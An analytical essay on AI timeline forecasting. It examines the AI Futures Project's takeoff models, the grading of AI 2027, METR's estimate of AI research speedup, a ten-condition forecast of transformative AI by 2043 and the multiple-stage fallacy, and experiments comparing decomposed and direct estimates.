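Lifland and colleagues say they prefer uplift to time horizons mainly because the choice of threshold matters much less. They also think uplift's growth is closer to exponential, but coding uplift is harder to measure. Kokotajlo arrived at his estimate of 2 by weighing METR's trial against the survey and a private estimate from Greenblatt, and these sources differ by more than a factor of three. The new method therefore depends less on an uncertain threshold and more on an uncertain estimate of current uplift, which better surveys and experiments could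 at least make more precise.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement was weak evidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three and the rest of the model was identical. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, although Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift calculation before he set his. They acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing.

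The August version also modeled takeoff in more detail. Earlier versions had let a company benefit from better algorithms without first training a new AI model with them. Adding the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the simulation left out similar delays, since real research has many more steps. He therefore gave a 25% chance that takeoff must take at least six months, even if the simulation produced a shorter one.

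### Grading AI 2027

Because AI 2027 included concrete numbers, it could be compared with what happened later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of events with the pace in their scenario. A score of 1 means that a quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about six months after the scenario came out, but AI 2027 had leading companies reaching that value in two months, so the pace was about a third of the prediction.

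Their overall figure was roughly 65%. Grouping the predictions into categories and then combining the categories gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. The choice of average greatly affects forecasts based on the score. Takeoff in AI 2027 begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing those 21 months by the score moves the start to April 2028 if the score is 58%, or to May 2027 if it is 84%.

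The separate results varied widely:

- On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve that Kokotajlo and Lifland had published, which contained an error.
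- AI's speedup of software research was far behind, at about 17% of the prediction.

The last score partly reflects timing. As a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog explains, METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down came out after AI 2027. The trial led AI 2027's authors to lower their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so by the end of the year the speedup had only reached the level they had originally estimated for early 2025. They thought the grade was arguably too harsh.

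By July 2026, a preliminary analysis put the overall pace closer to 75%. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, but it dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the scores are not strictly comparable. It still counted the prediction of how much attention the public would pay to AI. That prediction was the scenario's biggest error, but public attention does not affect how fast AI improves, and one of the forecasters later conceded that they perhaps should have left it out.

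Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. The first estimate only stretches the scenario's calendar, so a one-year takeoff becomes one of about 18 months. But the length of takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly the research gets harder, and revenue, valuations and benchmark scores in 2025 provide almost no evidence about either. Of the measures scored in February, only the speedup of research bears directly on takeoff, and it scored lowest. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The two judgements rest on different evidence, so the change between them only partly reflects events in the world, but nobody could have predicted it from the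 65% figure.

### The surprise in November

Soon after the model's release, Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager to compare its predictions with real data on how much AI speeds up research. METR's report was the first good opportunity to do so. The speedup of 1.7 is only inferred from METR's rough figures, but the forecast was at least made before they were published.

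In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave between a 35% and 65% chance that an AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. METR's report was the largest of many influences on their forecasts.

They supported the new dates with several simple calculations and a modified version of the full model:

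| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Taste keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Task automation | Anthropic keeps handing over research tasks at the recent rate | late 2027 |
| Uplift per capability point | Each new point on the capabilities index adds more speedup than the last | July or December 2027 |
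| Davidson's simple model | Software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The simulations that match a speedup of 1.7 are the right ones | February 2027 |

For research taste, including uncertainty about the inputs moves the date only two months earlier or later. For uplift per capability point, the date depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. It is December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if the whole speedup has come in the past year.

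The task-automation method extrapolates the rise in the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads." Anthropic put this share at 26%, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their compute.

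The forecast from these figures depends largely on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in March to 26% in August reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches 99% in April 2027. An exponential curve would have reached 100% in October 2026, which did not happen. The meaning of 100% is also unclear, since people would still provide high-level supervision, whereas a company with a superhuman AI researcher needs no human researchers. The tasks that staff hand over first are also probably the easiest.

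The filtered model keeps all the old input ranges but discards every simulation that does not match the speedup inferred for November. It gives an earlier date than the simple research-taste calculation because it includes further acceleration from automation, and because AI in the median matching simulation already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May, because this implies slower growth than in most of the simulations that match November alone.

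The February 2027 forecast therefore depends on treating 1.7 as correct. A forecaster who thought a result very unlikely and then saw a noisy measurement of it would normally settle between the original estimate and the measurement. Suppose the model's median for November had been 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and that an estimate like METR's is typically off by about 20%. Weighting the two by their precision gives a speedup of about 1.45. The authors could reply that the surprise shows the model's probabilities were wrong and should carry little weight, but then they would have little reason to trust the filtered forecast, which comes from the upper tail of the same distribution.

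### What went wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered changing the model's inputs and structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The first candidate on their list concerns AI that almost fully automates coding. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise suggests that coding uplift may be stronger than expected, or that AI may be better at the rest of research.

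Different inputs could explain the miss without any change in structure, since some of the simulations did reach 1.7. The model is sensitive enough to its inputs for this. With the others at their defaults, a time horizon that doubled every month would bring the superhuman AI researcher forward to January 2027. Research taste, which the model already included, is a plausible source of the error. Halstead had warned in August that the group was not using it as an indicator of when coding automation would arrive. He mentioned preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, an evaluation organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. However, a model with many adjustable inputs can match almost any single number, so a match is weak evidence that its structure is right.

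The model's history suggests a less comfortable explanation: correcting earlier errors may have made the forecast worse, even though it improved the reasoning. The largest part of the five-year delay relative to AI 2027 came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would help with research before coding was fully automated, and that estimate then proved too low. The cruder AI 2027 scenario came closer on this quantity, with events only five months ahead of it. The reasons for the reduction were good, because the old model contained a bug and neglected diminishing returns, but those errors may have been compensating for something that both models lacked.

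A third possibility is that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thought. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. With Greenblatt's constants, doubling experiment compute relative to the trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

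Extra experiment compute would considerably reduce the labour uplift needed to explain the speedup. Suppose progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI and experiment compute are the only causes. With the same constants, AI must supply a labour uplift of 4.7 if experiment compute stayed on trend, but only 2.7 if it doubled. The lower figure is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from code output, and AI alone would then speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.5. Halstead had noted in August that the model's figures for compute growth dated from December and that he now expected more investment. If experiment compute is the explanation, better data would improve the model more than a different level of detail would.

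Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings and used an uplift of 7 to explain them. He later calculated that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI models. He doubted that its researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3. The two figures are not fully comparable, because GPT-5.2 is itself a capable model and the OpenAI answers leave out the help it already gave. The question is still useful because it makes people compare AI with resources whose value they already know.

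Data on tasks inside companies also fit poorly with the idea that events are ahead of AI 2027. Naam calculates that at 80% success, the time horizons in the original scenario are more than 110 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. Events are ahead of the scenario by one measurement and far behind it by another, so AI may be speeding up research without being able to do long projects alone, and a single speedup figure cannot distinguish between these two kinds of progress.

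METR measured only the period before full automation, which also matters for takeoff. Tadepalli argues that its report offers no evidence on how long it would take to get from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from other fields, which better AI research cannot supply quickly. Davidson partly disagrees, treating the report as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner and moderate evidence that progress will accelerate afterwards, because it bears on the loop in which better AI produces more research and more research produces better AI. But that loop is within AI research, so his argument does not answer Tadepalli's point about other fields.

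### Extrapolations chosen after the surprise

The simple trends have not yet been shown to forecast better than the complicated model, because the authors published the forecasts based on them after they knew about the acceleration. Anyone who looks for a trend after an unusually fast year will find several that lead to early dates. Cotra made another such calculation the day after METR's report, in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds.

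The six methods are also not independent, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate forecasts would be. Most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. The research-taste calculation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and uses the filtered simulations as a guide to plausible inputs.

A fair comparison would use only the information available in August to make each method's forecast for November. We can do this for the simple uplift calculation. With Kokotajlo's medians, coding uplift grows from 2 to about 2.5 in three months. Even if AI helped as much with all other research work as with coding, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast under Greenblatt's constants. The simple calculation would therefore also have missed 1.7, either because its input for the present was too low or because 1.7 is too high.

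Extending the trend in the staff's own reports would have worked better, at least for predicting what people later reported. Staff reported an average labour uplift of 4 in April, and Lifland and colleagues' corrected doubling time was 3.5 months, which gives about 11 for October. In informal polls that month, the reported figure reached 12. But the polls asked people to respond with emoji in a chat channel, so they are hardly comparable to the survey. A true labour uplift of 12 would also make overall progress almost three times as fast, well above METR's estimate, so the trend would have predicted the actual speedup much less accurately.

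Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows a better way to choose between simple and complicated curves. In April, it fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, then compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. The same procedure could score models of research automation. A simplified version of the AI Futures Model would suit this test, because a researcher at METR had published it by February 2026, long before anybody knew the result.

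Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting for not having taken the companies' own statements seriously. He agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The methods' forecast dates range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, so the methods will soon be easier to tell apart. If Anthropic still needs its human researchers next autumn, the filtered model will look much too fast, while the date forecast by the labour-uplift trend will still be most of a year away.

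## Multiplying ten conditions: a forecast of transformative AI by 2043

Forecasters can break down a probability as well as a date or a speed. They list the conditions an event requires and multiply the chances of each. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this for transformative AI by 2043 in their entry to a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They listed ten conditions and estimated a 0.4% probability that all would be met.

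In this forecast, "transformative" means AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. That is a higher bar than the end of takeoff, which involves only cognitive tasks. Even so, 0.4% is far below the roughly even odds that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026 for takeoff ending before 2028.

### The ten probabilities

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. The last two columns show what the final result would be if only one probability changed.

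| Condition | Probability | Product so far | Result if 10 points higher | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AI exist | 60% | 60% | 0.47% | 0.67% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | 0.65% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 0.47% | 0.67% |
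| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 0.49% | 0.87% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.57% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.44% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | 0.46% | 0.57% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% | 0.44% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | 0.42% | 0.42% |

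Changing one number by ten points barely matters, but small changes to all of them do. Ten points more on every line (up to 100%) gives 2.3%, and ten points less gives 0.03%. Halving every chance of failure gives 12%, so a reader who disagrees mildly with each line can end up 30 times higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a result above 10% would need unreasonably high probabilities. It would need ten that average 79%, while theirs average 58%. (Both are geometric means.)

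Evidence up to late 2026 bears mostly on the first three conditions. AI now does a substantial share of the research at Anthropic and seems to be speeding it up, which makes the algorithms more likely to arrive in time. The cost condition required an improvement of about five orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander's review of Bio Anchors used a recent rate of progress at which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If that rate continues, algorithms alone would provide the improvement in ten and a half years from 2023. The rate mainly describes training, though, and it may not last.

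The cost estimate also depended on how much computation a human brain does. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought the paper's figure was far too high and tested it against driving. By his reading, the paper gave AI less than a 15% chance of matching a brain by 2043 using 10¹⁷ operations per second. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, it would need 10¹⁶, about a hundred times what self-driving cars used in 2023. On those numbers, self-driving cars should hardly work, but driverless taxis now carry the public in several American cities.

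Even if the first three conditions were certain, the forecast would rise only to about 10%, the product of the other seven probabilities. Progress in automating AI research is at best indirect evidence about robots, power stations and wars. If derailments are equally likely in every year, avoiding them for the first three and a half years raises the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to about 45%.

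### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several critics thought the forecast was an example of the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this name in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* for listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a small number. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall.

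Trump's win is weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% chance do happen. A comparison from March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages, is more informative. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Silver had apparently set the later probabilities too low for a case in which Trump had already passed the earlier stages.

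Yudkowsky blames three mistakes: people do not properly condition later stages on earlier successes, they leave out alternative routes, and they avoid assigning extreme probabilities to single stages.

Poor conditioning can have a very large effect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of five technical steps has a 95% chance of success. Otherwise progress is slow, and each step has a 30% chance. Each step considered alone has about a 50% chance of success, and multiplying the five probabilities gives 3%. The correct probability that all five succeed is 23%, because each success is evidence that progress is fast. The probability of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, should therefore rise from 50% to 67%, 83%, 91% and 94%.

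Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's five technical probabilities do not rise like this, but their steps also differ in difficulty. Sanders replied to critics that he and Allyn-Feuer had conditioned their estimates, and that without the earlier successes they would have given the growth of chip production a probability far below 46%. He conceded more about the war estimate, which is supposed to assume that chip production has already grown massively. He accepted that they might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories, in which an invasion of Taiwan could cut off much of the world's chip supply.

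People who know the rule may still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

Christiano had a more basic objection, which better conditioning would not fix. Most of the ten conditions would make transformative AI easier, but it could still arrive without some of them. He compared the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent, normally distributed numbers will be above its average, which is 50%. Requiring each of the five numbers to be above its own average gives 1 in 32, because this ignores the cases in which a high number makes up for a low one.

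The same kind of trade-off appears throughout the forecast. Better algorithms reduce the need for cheap chips. Christiano argued that very capable AI might manage with existing robot bodies, and that somewhat less capable AI could still be transformative with humanoid robots costing millions of dollars each. He also objected to using the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence for several separate obstacles. If the algorithms were inadequate and the computers far too small, either problem could explain the slow progress, which would then be little evidence for a third obstacle.

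Alternative routes to transformative AI can raise the forecast even if the ten original probabilities stay the same. One critic proposed three events that might still lead to it if the ten conditions failed: an international race to build AI, a breakthrough made by expensive early AI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the forecast rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. With a 1% chance each, it rises to about 3%. The critic conceded that a world that fails the technical conditions may be decades behind, and that no boom could close such a gap by 2043. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly included such routes and that including them would give much higher numbers.

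The reluctance to use extreme probabilities matters more as the list of steps gets longer. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step cannot give a ten-step event more than 35%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* calculates that a forecaster would have needed something like 80% for Trump's fifth stage and 90% for his sixth to match the markets in March 2016. Those numbers sound overconfident to anyone who has read that people's 90% predictions often fail.

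Sanders attributed the low result to uncertainty, since he and Allyn-Feuer considered most of the steps far from guaranteed. But multiplying the estimates turns moderate doubt about ten steps into 99.6% confidence that the event will not happen. That confidence is justified only if every step is necessary and the estimates do not share a bias, which multiplication would compound.

### What a direct estimate can hide

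The multiplication is sound, because if every condition is necessary and every probability assumes the earlier successes, the product is exactly the probability of the event. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) thought it premature to call the method a fallacy on the basis of two examples, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people for later revival) would work. Nobody can check the cryonics estimate yet.

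Kaufman pointed out that businesses use the same method to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. They estimate the share who continue at each step and multiply, which he thought worked much better than guessing the total. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, also replied to Yudkowsky, recalling that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time. However, businesses can measure each step on thousands of customers, and nobody has such data for the invention of transformative AI.

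The best argument for listing conditions is that people judge combinations of events badly when they consider them as a whole. Maya Bar-Hillel showed this with bets in 1973. Her participants preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. People seem to start from the 90% and not reduce it enough.

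Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a larger error among professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47% and the first group's was 0.14%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story more believable. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

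A story about AI can have the same effect. Someone who imagines AI making a scientific breakthrough and then taking over most jobs may never ask who will build the robots or the power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list makes those questions hard to avoid. A reader can agree that chips and robots should be considered separately and still reject the 0.4% estimate.

### Ways to succeed and ways to fail

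Listing possibilities also changes people's estimates, in a direction that depends on what they list. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Psychologists call splitting a category this way *unpacking*. Unpacking unnatural causes raised their total from 32% to 53%. The unpacked estimates for all deaths add up to 126%, so at least some of the increase must be an error.

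But a shorter list can also mislead. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the diagram named six categories, people assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed three of the categories, including the starting and ignition systems. The earlier answers implied that "all other problems" should now account for 47% of failures, but people assigned it only 14%, largely overlooking the missing causes.

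Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming unusual examples of a category could lower its judged probability, perhaps because people then thought less about the common ones.

Unpacking an event into specific possibilities usually makes it seem more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders unpacked "no transformative AI by 2043", since each of their ten necessary conditions implies a way to fail, such as regulation, war or expensive chips. They did not list the routes to success, so transformative AI seemed very unlikely.

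A forecast can depend on whether it lists ways for an event to happen or requirements for it, even if the forecaster is equally cautious about every item. Suppose the forecaster never gives a probability below 10% or above 90%. Ten independent ways for an event to happen, each with a 10% chance, give it a 65% chance. Ten requirements, each with a 90% chance, give it a 35% chance. With twenty items, the figures are 88% and 12%. An advocate of either conclusion can therefore get a more favorable figure by adding items to the list that supports it.

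Writing both lists lets the forecaster check the estimates, because the probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100%. If ten requirements imply a 0.4% chance of success but the possible routes seem to add up to 15%, one of the lists is wrong. The forecaster must then decide whether the requirements are really necessary or the routes are less likely than they seem.

### Asking about one condition

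A forecaster can also estimate the whole event twice, once as things stand and once assuming that some important condition has been met. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot study of how automation might accelerate AI progress. They recruited 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. Five of the experts had relevant degrees or research experience in machine learning. The sample was not meant to represent AI experts in general.

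The question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress would have to be three times as fast on average over those two years.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

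The condition reduced the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. METR concluded that seeing whether AI becomes competitive on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from different expectations about whether AI would reach that level.

The superforecasters' medians even put a rough limit on that expectation. If one person held both views, the 8% would have to be an average of 18% and some lower probability, weighted by the chance that the condition is met. Because the lower probability can't be less than zero, that chance could be at most 44%. The experts' medians hardly differ, which would make sense if they already expected AI to meet the condition or thought it made little difference. (Medians from a group need not fit together like one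 person's beliefs, so this shows only how the answers could be checked.)

The researchers also asked about AI beating humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench. This condition was less useful because many participants already expected it to be met by 2027, so assuming it changed their forecasts little. Experts gave median probabilities above 18% to extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, while superforecasters stayed below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, though useful for another question, did not close that gap.

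A forecaster can estimate the overall probability twice, with and without assuming a particular event, to show how much they would learn from it. In the ten-condition forecast, success on algorithms raises the result from 0.4% to 0.67% if the other nine numbers stay fixed. A superforecaster who moves from 8% to 18% assuming success on month-long projects can also account for what that success would imply about every other obstacle, without naming them all. Because the two estimates aren't multiplied together, caution about one condition can't bring the answer close to zero. But this method won't uncover a forgotten requirement, which a longer list might.

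With only ten superforecasters, the pilot study is far too small for its exact figures to matter. The median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, and on several questions participants disagreed by orders of magnitude. Some also seemed to interpret the acceleration differently, despite a detailed definition. If Yudkowsky is right that people react too weakly to imagined surprises, the superforecasters would give an estimate higher than 18% after actually seeing such an AI.

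AI has not clearly met the condition yet, because the very long software tasks that Redwood Research described were easy to check, while the study asked about open-ended research. The last two-year period that could count for the main question begins in January 2027, so the answer should be known 14 years before the ten-condition forecast's deadline of 2043, if experts can agree on how to measure effective compute.

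## Experiments that compare divided and direct estimates

Nobody knows the true value of a progress multiplier, so researchers can't tell from takeoff forecasts alone whether dividing an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested this on questions with known answers, such as how much tobacco the United States produces. Dividing the estimate often made it much more accurate when people had no idea of the total, but sometimes made it less accurate when they had some idea.

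### Polaroid film and postcards

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students up to five questions. A random half of each class estimated the total directly. The other half answered a list of smaller questions, which the researchers had written without knowing the true totals.

One question asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The divided version asked for six numbers, shown here with invented but plausible guesses:

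| Sub-question | Guess | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Population of the United States | 200 million | 200 million people |
| People in the average family | 4 | 50 million families |
| Share of families with a camera | 70% | 35 million families |
| Share of those with a Polaroid | 20% | 7 million families |
| Packs used per Polaroid owner | 5 | 35 million packs |
| Share of that film in colour | 80% | 28 million packs |

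The true answer was 51 million, so the total from these guesses is too low by a factor of 1.8. Armstrong and colleagues measured accuracy with this *error ratio*, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

The guesses require no knowledge of film sales, only of families and cameras, which any student had seen. Half of the guesses are percentages, which also limits how wrong they can be. If someone guesses 20%, the true figure can be at most five times higher.

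The table gives the median error ratios, with the separate groups of students in order:

| Question | Direct | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the United States | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Polaroid film | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a contest | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

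Divided estimates did significantly better than direct ones in nine of the 13 comparisons and slightly worse in only one. Division also prevented many of the worst errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the divided ones. But the size of the benefit varied widely. Division cut the median error for tobacco 49-fold in one group and only 1.6-fold in another, with about 25 students answering each version.

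The postcard question most resembles a takeoff forecast. A radio station and a chewing-gum company offered a free rock concert to the Philadelphia high school that sent in the most handwritten postcards, and the schools sent 66.5 million. Dividing the question helped, but the typical answer was still wrong by a factor of more than 100. If 5 million people lived in the area, 7% of them were in high school and a fifth of those took part, the 70,000 participants wrote an average of 950 postcards each. Someone who got everything else right but guessed 10 postcards each would underestimate the total by a factor of 95. The population and the school enrolment are easy to estimate, but the number of postcards per participant is about as hard to guess as the total.

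Even so, the division is a good way to catch absurd totals. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) admitted that the original article had misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion, and that other researchers had repeated the number in their papers without questioning it. The same arithmetic would have given 950,000 postcards per participant.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran a side test in which 11 students divided two of the questions on their own. They did worse on both than 11 students who received a ready-made division, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

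### When division did harm

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that dividing an estimate helps only when the total is both extreme and uncertain. People have little intuition for hundreds of millions, so they tend to replace a very large number with one that looks more reasonable. Sub-questions can avoid such numbers. To test this, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed 15 problems from the 1975 study and a similar 1988 study by MacGregor and colleagues. They counted a number as extreme if it had more than seven digits.

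| Type of problem | Study | Number of problems | Direct error | Divided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme and uncertain | 1988 | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| Extreme and uncertain | 1975 | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| Neither | 1988 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Not extreme | 1975 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The paper gives the improvement in the top row as "a factor of 96.3", which is 99.3 minus 3.0. Dividing is more informative. The error became 33 times smaller in that row and about 3 times smaller in the second.

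MacGregor and Armstrong then ran new experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. They lowered the threshold for "extreme" to seven digits, so the last six rows of the table count as extreme.

| Quantity | True value | Direct error | Divided error | Effect of division on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 3.71 inches | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times smaller |
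| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times larger |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times larger |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times larger |
| Area of the United States | 3.5 million square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 times smaller |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times larger |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times smaller |
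| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 times smaller |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times smaller |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times smaller |

The paper reports "approximately a 20-fold improvement" for the extreme quantities, but it again calculates this figure by subtracting the ratios. The median improvement is closer to threefold, and only the results for area, accidents and wheat are statistically significant. For the four smaller quantities, the median error grew by a factor of about 1.4.

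The question about Argentine immigrants shows how dividing an estimate can make it worse. The divided version started from the population of the United States, and the median guess for that was off by a factor of two. Getting from about 250 million people to 2,800 immigrants then means multiplying by roughly 1 in 90,000, and few people have an intuition for such a small fraction. People who guessed directly needed neither number. The middle half of their answers covered a tenfold range, compared with about 140-fold for the divided answers.

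MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that a forecaster should divide only if people can estimate the parts better than the whole. They recommended a pretest that compares how widely people's answers spread under each method, and using the direct estimate if its spread is narrower. Their own data support this advice rather well. In nine of the ten problems, the method with the narrower spread was also the more accurate one, whereas the rule about extreme numbers gets eight right. (Part of this is mechanical, since widely scattered answers can't all be close to the truth.)

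The spread rule fails on car accidents, where division helped most. The direct guesses agreed fairly closely, with the middle half between 100,000 and 1.5 million, but most were far too low, since the true number was 24 million.

Shared mistakes are also the main danger within a divided estimate. Donald MacGregor's handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that estimates made by multiplication are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. The chapter suggests dividing the same problem in several ways, asking several people and combining the results. That helps only if the divisions don't share a bad input.

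### Confidence in divided estimates

A divided estimate might be useful even without being more accurate, if it gave people a better idea of how wrong they could be. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people for the probability that their answer was within 10% of the truth.

| Method | Average stated probability | Answers actually within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.9% | 10.9% |
| Divided | 32.6% | 9.0% |

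The gap between confidence and success shrank from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, which MacGregor and Armstrong describe as a modest gain in calibration. But people using either method were right only about a quarter as often as they expected. The divided version mostly made people less confident, and they also rated their knowledge of the topic lower on all six questions for which the researchers collected ratings, perhaps because the list reminded them how much they didn't know.

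The opposite happened in AI 2027, where the estimate built from the long list of factors had the narrowest interval of the three. This may be because the participants judged their final answers, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated their interval from the ranges of the separate factors, assuming independent errors. People who make a fresh judgement about the final number can take into account any doubts they have about the list.

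### Forecasts of time series

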